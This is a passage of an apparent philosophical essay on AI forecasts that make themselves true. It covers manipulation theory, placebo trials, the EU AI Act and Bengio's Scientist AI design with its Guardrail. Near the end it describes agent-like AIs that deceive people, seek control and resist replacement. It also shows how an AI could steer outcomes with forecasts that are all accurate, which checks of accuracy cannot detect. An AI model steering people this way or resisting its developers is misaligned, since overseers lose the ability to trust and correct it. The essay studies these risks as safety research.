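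If the AI stays silent, the founder's chance may fall below the baseline of 0.4, which assumes that investors are not expecting a forecast. If they know that the AI answers most questions of this kind, they may take a refusal as a bad sign and invest less. They would be right to do so if the AI stayed silent only when it could not truthfully say something encouraging.

A fixed default, such as always announcing the highest true probability, makes the startup's chances depend on how the founder words her question, though it sounds more impartial than choosing by outcome. The rule gives 0.9 when she asks how likely the startup is to succeed. But if she asks how likely it is to fail, the true forecasts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the same rule announces a 90% chance of failure. Announcing the true forecast closest to the baseline avoids this problem, but it gives her a 0.1 chance of success every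 time. Tossing a coin between 0.1 and 0.9 gives her an average chance of 0.5, which is better than silence but hardly neutral.

There is still a case for silence, because it leaves the founder where she would have been without the AI. Many people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help them, and an AI that announces 0.1 lowers her chance, while one that says nothing only fails to raise it. There is also a case for a default, because people can know it in advance and check that the AI followed it, which is one reason to consider rules that limit the AI's discretion. Premise 2 therefore shows that supporters of silence or a default have to defend the outcomes they lead to, just as a supporter of the benign choice does, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

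### When the best forecast has losers

The argument so far leaves open whose outcome counts. Suppose two founders, Ana and Ben, are competing for the same investor, so the AI could truthfully forecast a 0.9 chance of success for either founder and 0.1 for the other. If the AI says nothing, each has a 0.4 chance.

Three AIs could each claim to choose the best outcome and still act differently. Either pair raises the expected number of successes from 0.8 to 1, so an AI that counted only the total would prefer either one to silence. If it also judged Ana's product slightly more useful, it would announce the pair that favours her. Ben's chance would then fall from 0.4 to 0.1, although his business might be as well run as hers. A second AI, which refused to leave anyone worse off than they would be under silence, would say nothing. A third might toss a coin between the pairs. Each founder would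 then have an average chance of 0.5, so both should prefer the coin toss to silence beforehand, even though one of them will end up with 0.1.

Investors are better protected than competitors such as Ben, who cannot choose whether to take the risk. If investors know what they would earn from a success and the forecast is accurate, they can decide whether a 90% chance is worth their money.

The conflict is sharper when one of the interested parties decides what the AI counts as "best". For example, a bank's borrowers might have a 10% chance of defaulting if it charges them 15% interest and a 30% chance if it charges them 50%. The bank charges the lower rate when its AI forecasts a 10% risk and the higher rate when it forecasts 30%, so either forecast would come true for every applicant. On a loan of $1,000, if defaulters repay nothing, the bank makes an average profit of $35 at the lower rate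 (0.9 × $1,150 − $1,000) and $50 at the higher rate (0.7 × $1,500 − $1,000). The 30% forecast is therefore better for the bank, while the 10% forecast is better for the borrower. If the bank told its AI to announce whichever true forecast was best for the bank, the forecasts would all be accurate, but three times as many borrowers would default as under the 10% forecast.

A supporter of the benign choice can reply by limiting the argument to cases where one true forecast is at least as good as every alternative, including silence, for everyone it affects. The depositors in a sound bank are all better off with a forecast of calm, and the student's higher forecast helps her with little harm to anyone else (unless places are limited). In such cases nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. In other cases, accuracy and evidence do not determine how to weigh them, and premise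 4 amounts to letting whoever designed the AI decide.

### Mistakes that look like good predictions

The AI may choose badly, either because its designers gave it the wrong values or because it misjudged what the alternatives would lead to. Ordinary forecasters discover their mistakes when events prove them wrong. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling forecasts remove this check, resulting in what they call "errors without error signals". The outcome matches the forecast, so nobody looks for a fault.

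The bank's loans show how this could happen without bad intentions. Suppose the AI forecasts a 30% risk of default for 500 applicants from one postcode and a 10% risk for 500 from another, although postcode makes no difference to whether people repay. The bank charges the first group a higher rate, and about 150 of them default, compared with 50 in the second group. The forecasts were accurate and seem to have separated risky borrowers from safe ones, even though the AI had no useful information about any of them. If it had forecast 10% for everyone, about 100 people would have defaulted instead of 200.

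King and Mertens describe two ways such a mistake then reinforces itself. First, the bank sees that the scores have a good record and relies on them more heavily, for instance by using them for mortgages too. Second, engineers may train the next version of the AI on the new defaults, which, because of a bias that began by accident, now show people from the first postcode defaulting three times as often.

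It is also hard to hold anyone responsible. If a borrower complains, the AI's developers can reply that they only predicted the default, and the bank can reply that it only acted on the prediction. King and Mertens trace this to a "process mistake", which is treating something as fixed when one's own activity affects it. A deliberate choice of forecast is better in this respect than an accidental one, because an AI that compares the forecasts before choosing has at least identified its own influence, and people can ask its developers to justify the choice.

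Knowing about the influence does not restore the missing feedback, though. In King and Mertens's medical example, doctors test a patient in a coma and predict a poor outcome, meaning death or a severe disorder of consciousness. Based on this prediction and the patient's interests, they withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The doctors know that their prediction will lead to this decision, and they do not want the patient to die. But if the test was wrong and the patient would have recovered, nobody will ever know. After many such cases, doctors may trust the test more because it has never visibly failed, although they have learned nothing about how accurate it is.

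An AI choosing among true forecasts gets less corrective feedback when it is too pessimistic about how people will react than when it is too optimistic. If it wrongly thinks that a forecast of 0.9 would not come true and so announces 0.1, about one founder in ten succeeds, which seems to confirm its judgment and hides the mistake. If it announces 0.9 and the founders' chance of success rises only to 0.6, about 60 in a hundred will succeed instead of 90, and anyone keeping records will notice the error.

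King and Mertens suggest controlled studies in which some people do not act on the forecasts. The bank could lend to a few hundred randomly chosen applicants from each postcode at the ordinary rate, whatever their scores. About 10% of each group would default, which would show that the scores had been causing the difference in default rates. In another example, a fault makes a police department's predictions of crime hotspots essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the predictions look accurate. A second captain uses the predictions only to share out the difficult patrols fairly, without changing how many officers go where, and sees within a month that the predictions are worthless.

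A comparison group that receives no forecast shows what happens without one, but not whether another true forecast would have led to a better outcome. Testing that requires announcing the alternative to similar people and comparing the results. This is feasible for small loans but much harder for a country's banks, where everybody hears the same announcement. Doctors cannot withdraw life support at random. In such cases the AI could at least record every candidate forecast and the outcome it expected from each, so that reviewers could question the choice even if the announced forecast came true.

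These problems arise whether the AI picks a forecast by its outcome, by a fixed default or through an accident of training, so they do not show that choosing by outcome is worse. They do undermine one easy defence of choosing by outcome, that the AI has earned our trust by being right.

As for honesty, the announcement is true, since founders who hear 0.9 succeed nine times in ten. But an investor may take it as a report of the chance the startup had anyway, which was only 0.4. King and Mertens think that a deliberate self-fulfilling prediction always depends on somebody's confusion, and that it stops being a prediction once everyone knows the forecaster chose the figure to bring it about. Yet the depositors in the sound bank could know exactly why the AI predicted calm, and each would still do best to leave her money in as long as she expected the others to do the same. Investors, though,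 might react less strongly to 0.9 if they knew how the AI had picked it, and an AI that relies on their not knowing is easier to accuse of manipulation.

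## Whether the choice manipulates the audience

An AI is not lying when it tells investors that the founder's chance is 0.9. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein quotes a definition of a liar as someone who wants somebody else to believe a statement that the liar does not believe. The AI believes its forecast, because the founder's chance will be 0.9 once the investors have heard it.

People can also deceive one another with true statements. In one of Sunstein's examples, a seller tells a naive buyer that the house has needed no repairs for ten years, knowing that it will need plenty in the next six months. Similarly, an investor who hears the 0.9 forecast may think the startup already had that chance of success before the announcement. If the AI is counting on that mistake, it is deceiving the investor. But if the investor understands that the figure is high partly because other investors will hear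 it too, the investor has no false belief. Even then, choosing the figure for its effect on people may be manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Four of their accounts are especially relevant to forecasts, and three cases help to separate them. Suppose that in each case a gloomier forecast would also have come true:

- **The depositors:** An AI announces that nobody will withdraw from a sound bank. Each depositor expects the others to stay, so they all do.
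- **The teacher:** An AI tells a teacher that a certain pupil will bloom. She expects more of the pupil and teaches accordingly, and the pupil blooms.
- **The patient:** An AI tells a patient that some tablets will ease his pain. They contain no active ingredient, but he expects relief and feels it.

Given the small average effects of expectations on pupils and patients, the second and third cases would be unusual in practice.

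### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and could not easily become aware of. The depositors know that they are leaving their money in because they have read that the others will. The teacher knows that she has heard a forecast, but not that the pupil's progress depends on how she reacts to it. The patient thinks the tablets are working. On this account, the AI manipulates the teacher and the patient but not the depositors.

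The depositors may still not know that the AI could truthfully have predicted a run. This matters on a variant that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) attributes to Radim Belohrad, who thinks that manipulators hide their intention. On this view, an AI that appears only to report what will happen, but picks its forecast because of the outcome it leads to, would be manipulating the depositors too, unless it told them how it chose.

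Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, defines manipulation by the mistakes it induces. In 1996 he described it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. His 2025 "Mistake Account" adds pressure that makes people act against their own better judgement. The depositors make no such mistake, because the others really will stay. The teacher and the patient are also right about what will happen, but the teacher wrongly thinks somebody has found unusual promise in the pupil, and the patient wrongly thinks the tablets contain a drug.

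*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* explains that Noggle's account also depends on the norms endorsed by the person doing the influencing. A colleague who tells the teacher that a test identified the pupil, and sincerely believes it, is therefore not manipulating her. An AI is manipulating her if it knows that the forecast will come true only through her reaction and lets her think otherwise.

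Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, called a statement manipulative if it appeals too little to people's capacity to reflect and deliberate before they choose. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation slightly differently, as failing to *respect* that capacity. The forecast of calm isn't manipulative under either definition, because a depositor can use it to compare the $200 she would get by waiting with the $150 she would get by withdrawing. The teacher's case is mixed, because she may decide to set the pupil harder work but probably doesn't decide to be warmer.

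Sunstein's account is hard to apply to the patient, because feeling less pain is not a choice. The forecast interferes with a decision if he is still choosing between the tablets and a stronger drug, but not if he has already taken the tablets. The newer wording is stricter here, because an AI could fail to respect his capacity to choose just by deciding that he doesn't need to know what is in the tablets.

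Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that manipulation is negligent influence. Manipulators do not choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person, even if they have no wish to mislead. This account looks the hardest for a benign choice to satisfy, because the AI picks the forecast for its outcome. But "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" would each give the depositors a good reason to act accordingly, so an AI that cared only about giving them reasons would still need some other way to choose.

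On Klenk's account, whether the AI manipulates the depositors depends largely on what it would have done if calm had not been a true forecast. If it would have stayed silent, it cares whether they have a good reason to stay. If it would have announced calm anyway, it is negligent even when the forecast happens to be true. The algorithm in the Berlin inflation experiment had this fault, because in the recession it published helpful figures whether or not inflation was likely to reach them.

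The verdicts are as follows, assuming that the AI explains nothing and announces only forecasts that would come true:

| Manipulation as | Depositors | Teacher | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, unless a hidden intention is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Inducing a mistake | No | Yes, about why the pupil will bloom | Yes, about what the tablets do |
| Not respecting deliberation | No | Partly | Yes, if he still has a decision to make |
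| Indifference to giving reasons | No | Yes | Yes |

The accounts mostly agree because the forecast gives the depositors a reason to stay that is what it seems to be. The teacher, however, responds to a test result that does not exist, and the patient responds to a drug that is not there. The startup's investors fall in between, because the same announcement could inform some of them and manipulate others. Some may invest because they expect others to, and a well-funded startup is more likely to succeed. Others may take the forecast of 0.9 as a sign that the product is good.

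### Unavoidable, unintended and well-meant influence

A supporter of the benign choice can reply that the AI will influence people whatever it announces. Defenders of "nudges", which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented, make the same point about surgeons, who have to describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones can't help bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival out of the car just before the door closes.

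Jones harms his rival for his own gain, so the example counts most clearly against choices like the bank's decision to have its AI forecast a 30% risk of default because the bank earns more from the higher interest rate. It counts much less against the forecast of calm, which leaves every depositor better off and gives each of them a true and relevant reason to stay. That some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify either choice. The two choices differ in how the influence works and who gains from it.

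It is also unclear whether manipulation has to be intentional. If it does, an AI that picks 0.9 on purpose may be manipulating people, while one that drifts to 0.1 through retraining cannot be, even though the founder would much prefer 0.9. One alternative in the encyclopedia is to call a system manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. On that view, a system can be manipulative even if its developers leave the choice to chance.

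A good outcome also doesn't settle whether the influence was acceptable. Many philosophers think manipulation can be wrong even when it helps the person. Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you into achieving your own goal still imposes an end on you, because you were not free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Sunstein allows that a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people constantly use mild forms to put one another at ease. The most common of these views is that manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the wrong. If this view is right, the patient's relief might justify the forecast, but producing the same relief honestly would be better.

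### "Performative Paternalism"

Scientists faced a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many models predicted that infections would grow exponentially. People changed their behaviour, partly because of these predictions, and infections often grew only linearly. In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) considers whether scientists may use such effects on purpose. He calls doing so the "strategy of manipulation", partly in the neutral sense in which an engineer manipulates a machine.

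Philippe van Basshuysen and colleagues defended a limited version in 2021. They compared epidemiologists to a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy way of life. The doctor can be competent without knowing exactly how long the patient will live after taking up exercise. They argued that scientists should credit a model for its good effects, but only in hindsight, and should not build or select a model to produce them. Ortmann and Walter Veit went further in 2023, arguing that scholars should choose more hopeful models of climate negotiations to encourage cooperation. Inkeri Koskinen has defended a similar strategy for openly activist research.

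Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied in 2022 that influencing people is "never a legitimate purpose for a model". Social distancing had costs as well as benefits, and they thought scientists should help the public weigh these rather than publish unlikely worst cases to push people towards one answer.

Ortmann finds four separate wrongs in this objection:

- **Act obfuscation** is hiding what one is doing, by seeming to predict while trying to steer.
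- **Act appropriation** is taking over somebody else's job. A central bank may have a mandate to shape expectations about inflation, but a scientist usually has none.
- **Target obfuscation** is giving a distorted picture of the thing one is describing.
- **Target outcome** is Ortmann's name for bringing about a result that some of the people affected reject.

An AI that announces only true forecasts avoids the worst kind of target obfuscation, although it still misleads people if it presents 0.9 as the only figure that could have been right. It can avoid act obfuscation by explaining its choice, but this does less to address the other two wrongs. Nobody has appointed the AI to decide which startups get money, and Ben would object to a forecast that favoured Ana even if he knew how the AI had picked it.

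Ortmann considers several ways for scientists to avoid choosing outcomes and finds them all inadequate. He objects to judging effects only in hindsight because it requires scientists to ignore harm they can foresee. Another approach, which economists call endogenisation, is to build people's reactions into the model. For a single forecast, this means looking for a fixed point. Ortmann replies that the data may not exist, that the improved forecast can change behaviour in new ways, and that preferring it to the old one is still a choice between outcomes. There is a simpler problem in the startup case, because a complete model of the investors' reactions gives the AI three true forecasts and no way to choose between them.

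Donal Khosrowi proposes "orthogonality", which requires modellers to make the same decisions whatever they think of the likely outcomes. An AI with a fixed default, such as announcing the true forecast closest to the baseline, would meet this requirement. Ortmann thinks putting accuracy or simplicity ahead of foreseeable consequences is itself a questionable value judgement. That default would give the founder a 0.1 chance every time, even though the AI's developers could foresee this.

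Winsberg and Harvard want scientists to offer conditional statements, such as "if you exercise, you will live longer". This leaves the decision to the patient, but a depositor cannot decide whether 10% of the bank's customers withdraw. Ortmann adds that economists who keep warning that withdrawals by 10% would cause a run may make people so anxious that 5% is enough, which would make the conditional statement wrong too.

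Ortmann rejects these alternatives but defends some deliberate steering. He sees little problem with steering that is open and authorised, as when a government hires economists to design an auction. His harder case comes from Matthew Kopec, who argued in 2017 that a popular model of climate negotiations may be self-fulfilling. In this model, the "tragedy of the commons", each country does best by continuing to emit, whatever the others do. Governments that believe the model may give up on cooperation, which makes it true.

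Scientists who know this can keep using the model, replace it or say nothing. Ortmann argues that each option affects cooperation and that nobody can get the consent of everyone concerned, so the scientists act paternalistically whatever they do. He concludes that since they must choose one option, at least one must be justified.

That conclusion is plausible if there is no other option, though some philosophers would say that all of a person's options can be wrong. The list of options is the weaker point, because it leaves out explaining the choice to the public. Ortmann considers this and sets it aside, partly because a short summary for policymakers has no room for a detailed account of its own effects. An AI answering a founder's question usually does have room, so it can often be open about its effect on the outcome even if it cannot avoid having one.

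### Calls to manage such predictions

The people who build predictive systems have paid less attention to these questions. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) point out that researchers on algorithmic fairness have studied bias and discrimination at length but have said little about predictions that influence events. They call on the whole field to investigate and manage such predictions, and they assign new responsibilities to developers, organisations that use the systems, regulators and policymakers.

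Khosrowi and van Basshuysen make an earlier and more specific proposal in *Making a Murderer*, about tools that predict whether a defendant will commit further crimes. They argue that developers and users should make sure these tools predict only behaviour that does not depend on the prediction, and should be accountable for any harm that results if they fail to do so. This makes sense for a defendant, who should not suffer because a prediction helped to cause the behaviour it described. But it works badly for a public forecast, since announcing the founder's baseline chance would make that figure wrong.

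*Performative Power in Science* treats concentrated power, rather than influence itself, as the danger. It argues that one group of like-minded scientists should not have more influence than their expertise warrants, and that it may sometimes be better to have many influential voices than few. An AI that answers most founders' questions would have this kind of concentrated power. Several competing AIs would each have less, but they would be worse at calming a bank's depositors, who need to know that everyone has heard the same forecast.

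### Would the forecast survive an explanation?

Alan Strudler describes one kind of manipulation as changing what people do through a process that works only because they are unaware of it. To test whether its forecast does this, the AI could attach an explanation saying that other forecasts would also have come true and why it chose this one. If the forecast still comes true, it did not depend on people's ignorance. The explanation may itself change how people react, so the AI has to look for forecasts that would come true when announced with their explanations.

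The forecast of calm can pass the test for manipulation. A depositor's reason for staying was always that the others would stay, and learning that the AI chose the forecast because a run would hurt everyone does not remove that reason. The disclosure may even strengthen it, since everyone now knows that calm is in everyone's interest.

Arifovic and Jiang's experiment partly supports this. Most of their groups followed forecasts they knew to be random when seven in ten depositors had to wait for waiting to pay off, but not when nine in ten did. So an explanation could make a forecast of calm fail if people need to be very sure of one another and the explanation makes them slightly less sure.

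Central bankers sometimes steer expectations openly. In 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The speech became famous for calming the markets, and investors could see that this was its purpose. But the bank also had the means to intervene, so investors were responding to a promise as well as a prediction. A forecaster without that power might have achieved much less.

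Rosenthal and Jacobson's school experiment would not have worked if the teachers had known that the names were random, because they would have had no reason to expect more of the named children than of the others. An AI could truthfully tell a teacher that a pupil will bloom if she expects it, but if the same is true of another pupil, she has a reason to encourage both. Programmes that train teachers to have higher expectations do something like this openly.

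In the investors' case, the forecast of 0.9 might or might not still come true once the AI explains its choice. Suppose it doesn't, and the highest forecast that does is 0.7. The difference of 0.2 is roughly the part of the founder's advantage that depended on investors not knowing how the AI had picked the figure. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating them would announce 0.7 with the explanation, which is still much better for her than silence. If no good forecast would come true with the explanation, the AI would have to give up the benefit or not tell the investors how it chose.

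### Placebos and nudges that people know about

Doctors have tried the same test on patients. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave open-label placebos, which patients know to be inert, to some of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. They told these patients that the pills were like sugar pills but had produced improvement in clinical studies through "mind-body self-healing processes". After three weeks, 59% of them reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who received no pills but spent as much time with the researchers.

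A larger trial with 262 patients, which Anthony Lembo and colleagues published in 2021, compared open placebos with concealed ones. Symptom severity, scored on a 500-point scale, fell by about 91 points with open placebos, 100 with concealed ones and 52 with no pills. The difference between the two kinds of placebo was small enough to be due to chance. Concealing that the pills were inert seems to have added little for these patients.

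In *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, Fendel and colleagues (2025) pooled 60 randomised trials and found an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes but only 0.09 for objective ones. Researchers have found a similar difference with ordinary placebos. Patients benefited more than healthy volunteers (0.47 compared with 0.29).

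These results probably overstate how well open placebos work. Participants know whether they have received pills, so those without them may be disappointed, and those who took them may report improvement out of politeness. Volunteers for such trials may also be unusually open to the idea. The explanation they hear is often persuasive too, since researchers commonly tell patients that the placebo effect is powerful. An AI that replaced that claim with an accurate account of the evidence might get a smaller effect.

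Even so, the AI could use the trials to give the patient an honest forecast. It could tell him that the tablets contain no drug and that people who knowingly take such tablets often report somewhat less pain. He would then have no false belief about the tablets and could decide whether to take them. This forecast avoids all four accounts' objections to the original one, and he might still get most of the relief.

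Some nudges work even after people learn about them. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015) with hypothetical instructions for end-of-life medical care. One option on the form was preselected, and the researchers told people this either before they filled it in or afterwards, when they could still change their answers. The preselected option still influenced their choices. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found the same in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), where a preselected contribution to climate protection raised donations even when people knew its purpose.

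These experiments are weaker evidence about forecasts than the placebo trials. A preselected option can work without people believing anything, because they don't much mind which option they get or because changing it takes effort. But a forecast has no effect on people who stop believing it. The experiments do show that people don't necessarily resist an influence when someone points it out.

### Current rules

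The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm" to them or someone else. The provider need not have intended the harm.

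Because of the harm threshold, the ban would not normally apply to a benign choice that succeeds. The forecast of calm protects the depositors, and even a misleading forecast to the teacher would probably not cause significant harm. An AI that misled investors into backing Ana could come closer to breaking the ban if Ben lost his business as a result, because the law also counts harm to other people. The bank's 30% forecast harms borrowers, but it might escape the ban because the harm comes from a higher interest rate, not from impaired judgement. The Act therefore leaves much of what philosophers would call manipulation to other laws and to developers' own rules.

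Those rules apply even when nobody is harmed. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them not to create false impressions, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. It also tells them to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. One warning sign it gives is that the model is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover. A forecast of 0.9 with no explanation seems to fall short of this standard if the AI expects investors to take it for a report on the startup's quality. A sentence explaining how the AI chose the figure would largely fix that.

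OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids a model to steer users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda. The 2025 version counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. An AI that decided for itself which startups deserved to succeed would break this rule. If the founder asked for the highest forecast that would come true, an AI that gave it to her would be following her agenda. But her investors would not have made that request, so they would still need to know that she had.

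## Whether choosing by outcome makes a predictor an agent

Predictive AI is supposed to have no agenda of its own, so it could not steer people in pursuit of one. The case for its safety depends on this.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes how developers train today's leading models in two stages. A model first learns to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals. Developers then reward it, by trial and error, for results such as finished tasks or answers that human raters like. A system trained this way behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a capable system may start to do both without being asked, and may deceive people who obstruct it.

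A system with no stake in outcomes would gain nothing by lying or by preventing people from switching it off. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, compares such a system to a weather model, which calculates the chance of rain without caring whether it rains. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the work on Scientist AI, calls such a system "disinterested" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

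Choosing the forecast with the best outcome seems to give the AI a stake in what happens, even if the choice is benign. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A program that learns to sort things into two classes only by matching its observations has no such preference, but it does have one if its designers give double weight to one class.

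By that definition, an AI that tells the founder 0.9 because this makes her more likely to succeed is goal-directed. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally accurate, so the AI is choosing between them only by outcome.

Whether such a small preference is dangerous depends on what produces it. Imagine two AIs that both announce 0.9. One follows a fixed procedure for each question, listing the forecasts that would come true and announcing the one with the highest chance of success. The other is trying to make as many founders as possible succeed. This answer alone wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. But the second AI has a reason to announce 1, a false forecast that would raise the founder's chance to 0.95. It also has reasons to protect its reputation with investors, to turn founders against rival forecasters and to stop its developers from replacing it with a version that cares less about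 startups. The first AI has none of these reasons, because it only picks a forecast from its list.

### Predicting an event and intending it

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguishes predicting that something will happen from expressing an intention to bring it about, which helps to separate predictors from agents. The wording often does not show which a speaker is doing. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* discusses the sentence "I am going to fail this exam", which could be a weak student's prediction or the plan of a student who means to hand in a blank paper.

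The students differ in how they would justify the sentence. The weak student can point to evidence, such as last month's marks. The other doesn't need evidence and would explain why failing is attractive, perhaps because it will annoy their parents.

A single statement can both inform and instruct. In an example that resembles Velleman's nurse, Anscombe imagines a doctor who tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take the patient to the operating theatre. The remark informs the patient, gives the nurse an order, and expresses the doctor's decision.

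The forecast of 0.9 is mixed in a similar way. The AI can explain why it is accurate by citing evidence about how investors react. But that evidence can't explain why the AI announced 0.9 rather than 0.1, because it supports both. The AI can only answer that success would be better, which is the kind of reason that justifies an intention. An AI with a fixed default would give a different answer, for example that 0.9 was the highest true forecast, which is neither evidence nor a reason to want the founder to succeed.

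Later in the book, Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with the notes of a detective who follows him around the shop. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the notes, the detective has. This suggests a test for an AI that announces 0.9 and then finds that only 60% of such founders succeed. A predictor would correct the figure, while a system that intended the 90% would look for ways to raise the success rate, such as more persuasive wording. A benign choice counts as prediction by this test as long as the AI drops any forecast that stops coming true.

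### How Scientist AI separates prediction from choice

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for an AI that predicts without intending anything. The design's two main parts are the Predictor, a trained model that estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold, separate code that queries the Predictor and selects which answers to release.

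The Predictor learns from records that distinguish claims from facts. If a founder writes that sales have doubled, the record establishes only that she wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. This should let it learn from human text without adopting the writers' goals. Training pushes its estimate Q(y | x), the probability of y given x, towards P_n(y | x), the probability obtained by starting with a broad range of theories about the world and correctly updating on all n records. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly, and it may be wrong if the records are poor. Bengio and colleagues call P_n honest because it does not depend on any preference about outcomes.

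Consequence-invariant training forbids any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what its released answers cause. Besides ordinary reinforcement learning, this rules out, for example, a company releasing twenty versions and keeping the one with the best record, because that record would partly reflect what each version had caused. Later outcomes may enter the data for a future Predictor, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

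The Predictor still has to account for the effects of its answers, or it would give the founder a figure of 0.4. The Scaffold therefore queries it for what her chance would be if a particular figure q were released. The Predictor must treat the release as an intervention, as if somebody had set the figure by hand. If it treated the release as evidence, it might raise its estimate of her product's quality, on the grounds that a good forecaster would announce 0.9 only for a strong company. Treated as an intervention, the release can change the Predictor's forecast of what investors will do next week, but not its estimate of what the founder built last year.

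Each of these questions has one answer. If the Scaffold asks about enough values of q, it obtains the response function and can look for figures that satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

which is the same condition as g(p) = p. The choice between 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore arises only in the Scaffold.

If no forecast would come true, the Scaffold may release the one with the smallest error. In Hudson's intensive care unit, that forecast is again 70%, so selecting only for accuracy would leave the patients without extra care, even though no part of the system has a hidden goal.

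The Scaffold also runs a safety check, the Guardrail, for which the designers must name a harmful event H. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the Scaffold releases the answer and if it releases nothing, and the Scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk too much. The Scaffold measures the rise in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so doubling a small risk counts about the same whatever the starting level. If H were the founder's failure, announcing 0.1 would raise the probability of H from 0.6 to 0.9, or by about 1.8 in log-odds. A Guardrail with a limit of 1 would block that forecast and allow a forecast of 0.9.

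The Guardrail might not help the hospital's patients. If they would also get no extra care without a forecast, releasing the 70% forecast is no worse than saying nothing, so it would pass.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never releasing anything. They prove that, at every training step t,

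ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The left side is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous at that step. The Predictors that could exist before training are grouped into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far each is from P_n. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

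The inequality follows in a few lines once such a C_bad exists, but showing that the two numbers are small is much harder. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a Predictor acts as the Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to approve 100 damaging messages to each. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. For C_bad, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards those rare Predictors.

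The paper presents the chatbot figure only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small only because it treats the mistakes as independent. If one Predictor in a million fails to recognise that flattery can harm a vulnerable person, that one error could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the dangerous share would be at least one in a million. A reader's comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier Scientist AI paper, makes the related point that errors in a system's model of the world can have the same effect as persistent goals, even if the system has no hidden goals.

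Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding that happened to favour H would be dangerous, though they expect it to be rare. They say that nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the estimate right.

### A random walk that follows the forecast

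The formal version of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. If two futures are mirror images, and neither the past nor the Predictor's starting assumptions distinguish them, the Predictor must not favour either. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast that controls a random walk.

A counter starts at 0 on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. It moves right with whatever probability the AI announces, except that announcements below 1/4 count as 1/4 and those above 3/4 count as 3/4. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 therefore comes true.

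An AI could use this to bring the counter to 10. It would announce 3/4 whenever the counter was left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it was right of 10. The counter would drift right by half a place per step and reach 10 after 20 steps on average. All the forecasts would be accurate, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that the AI was steering the counter.

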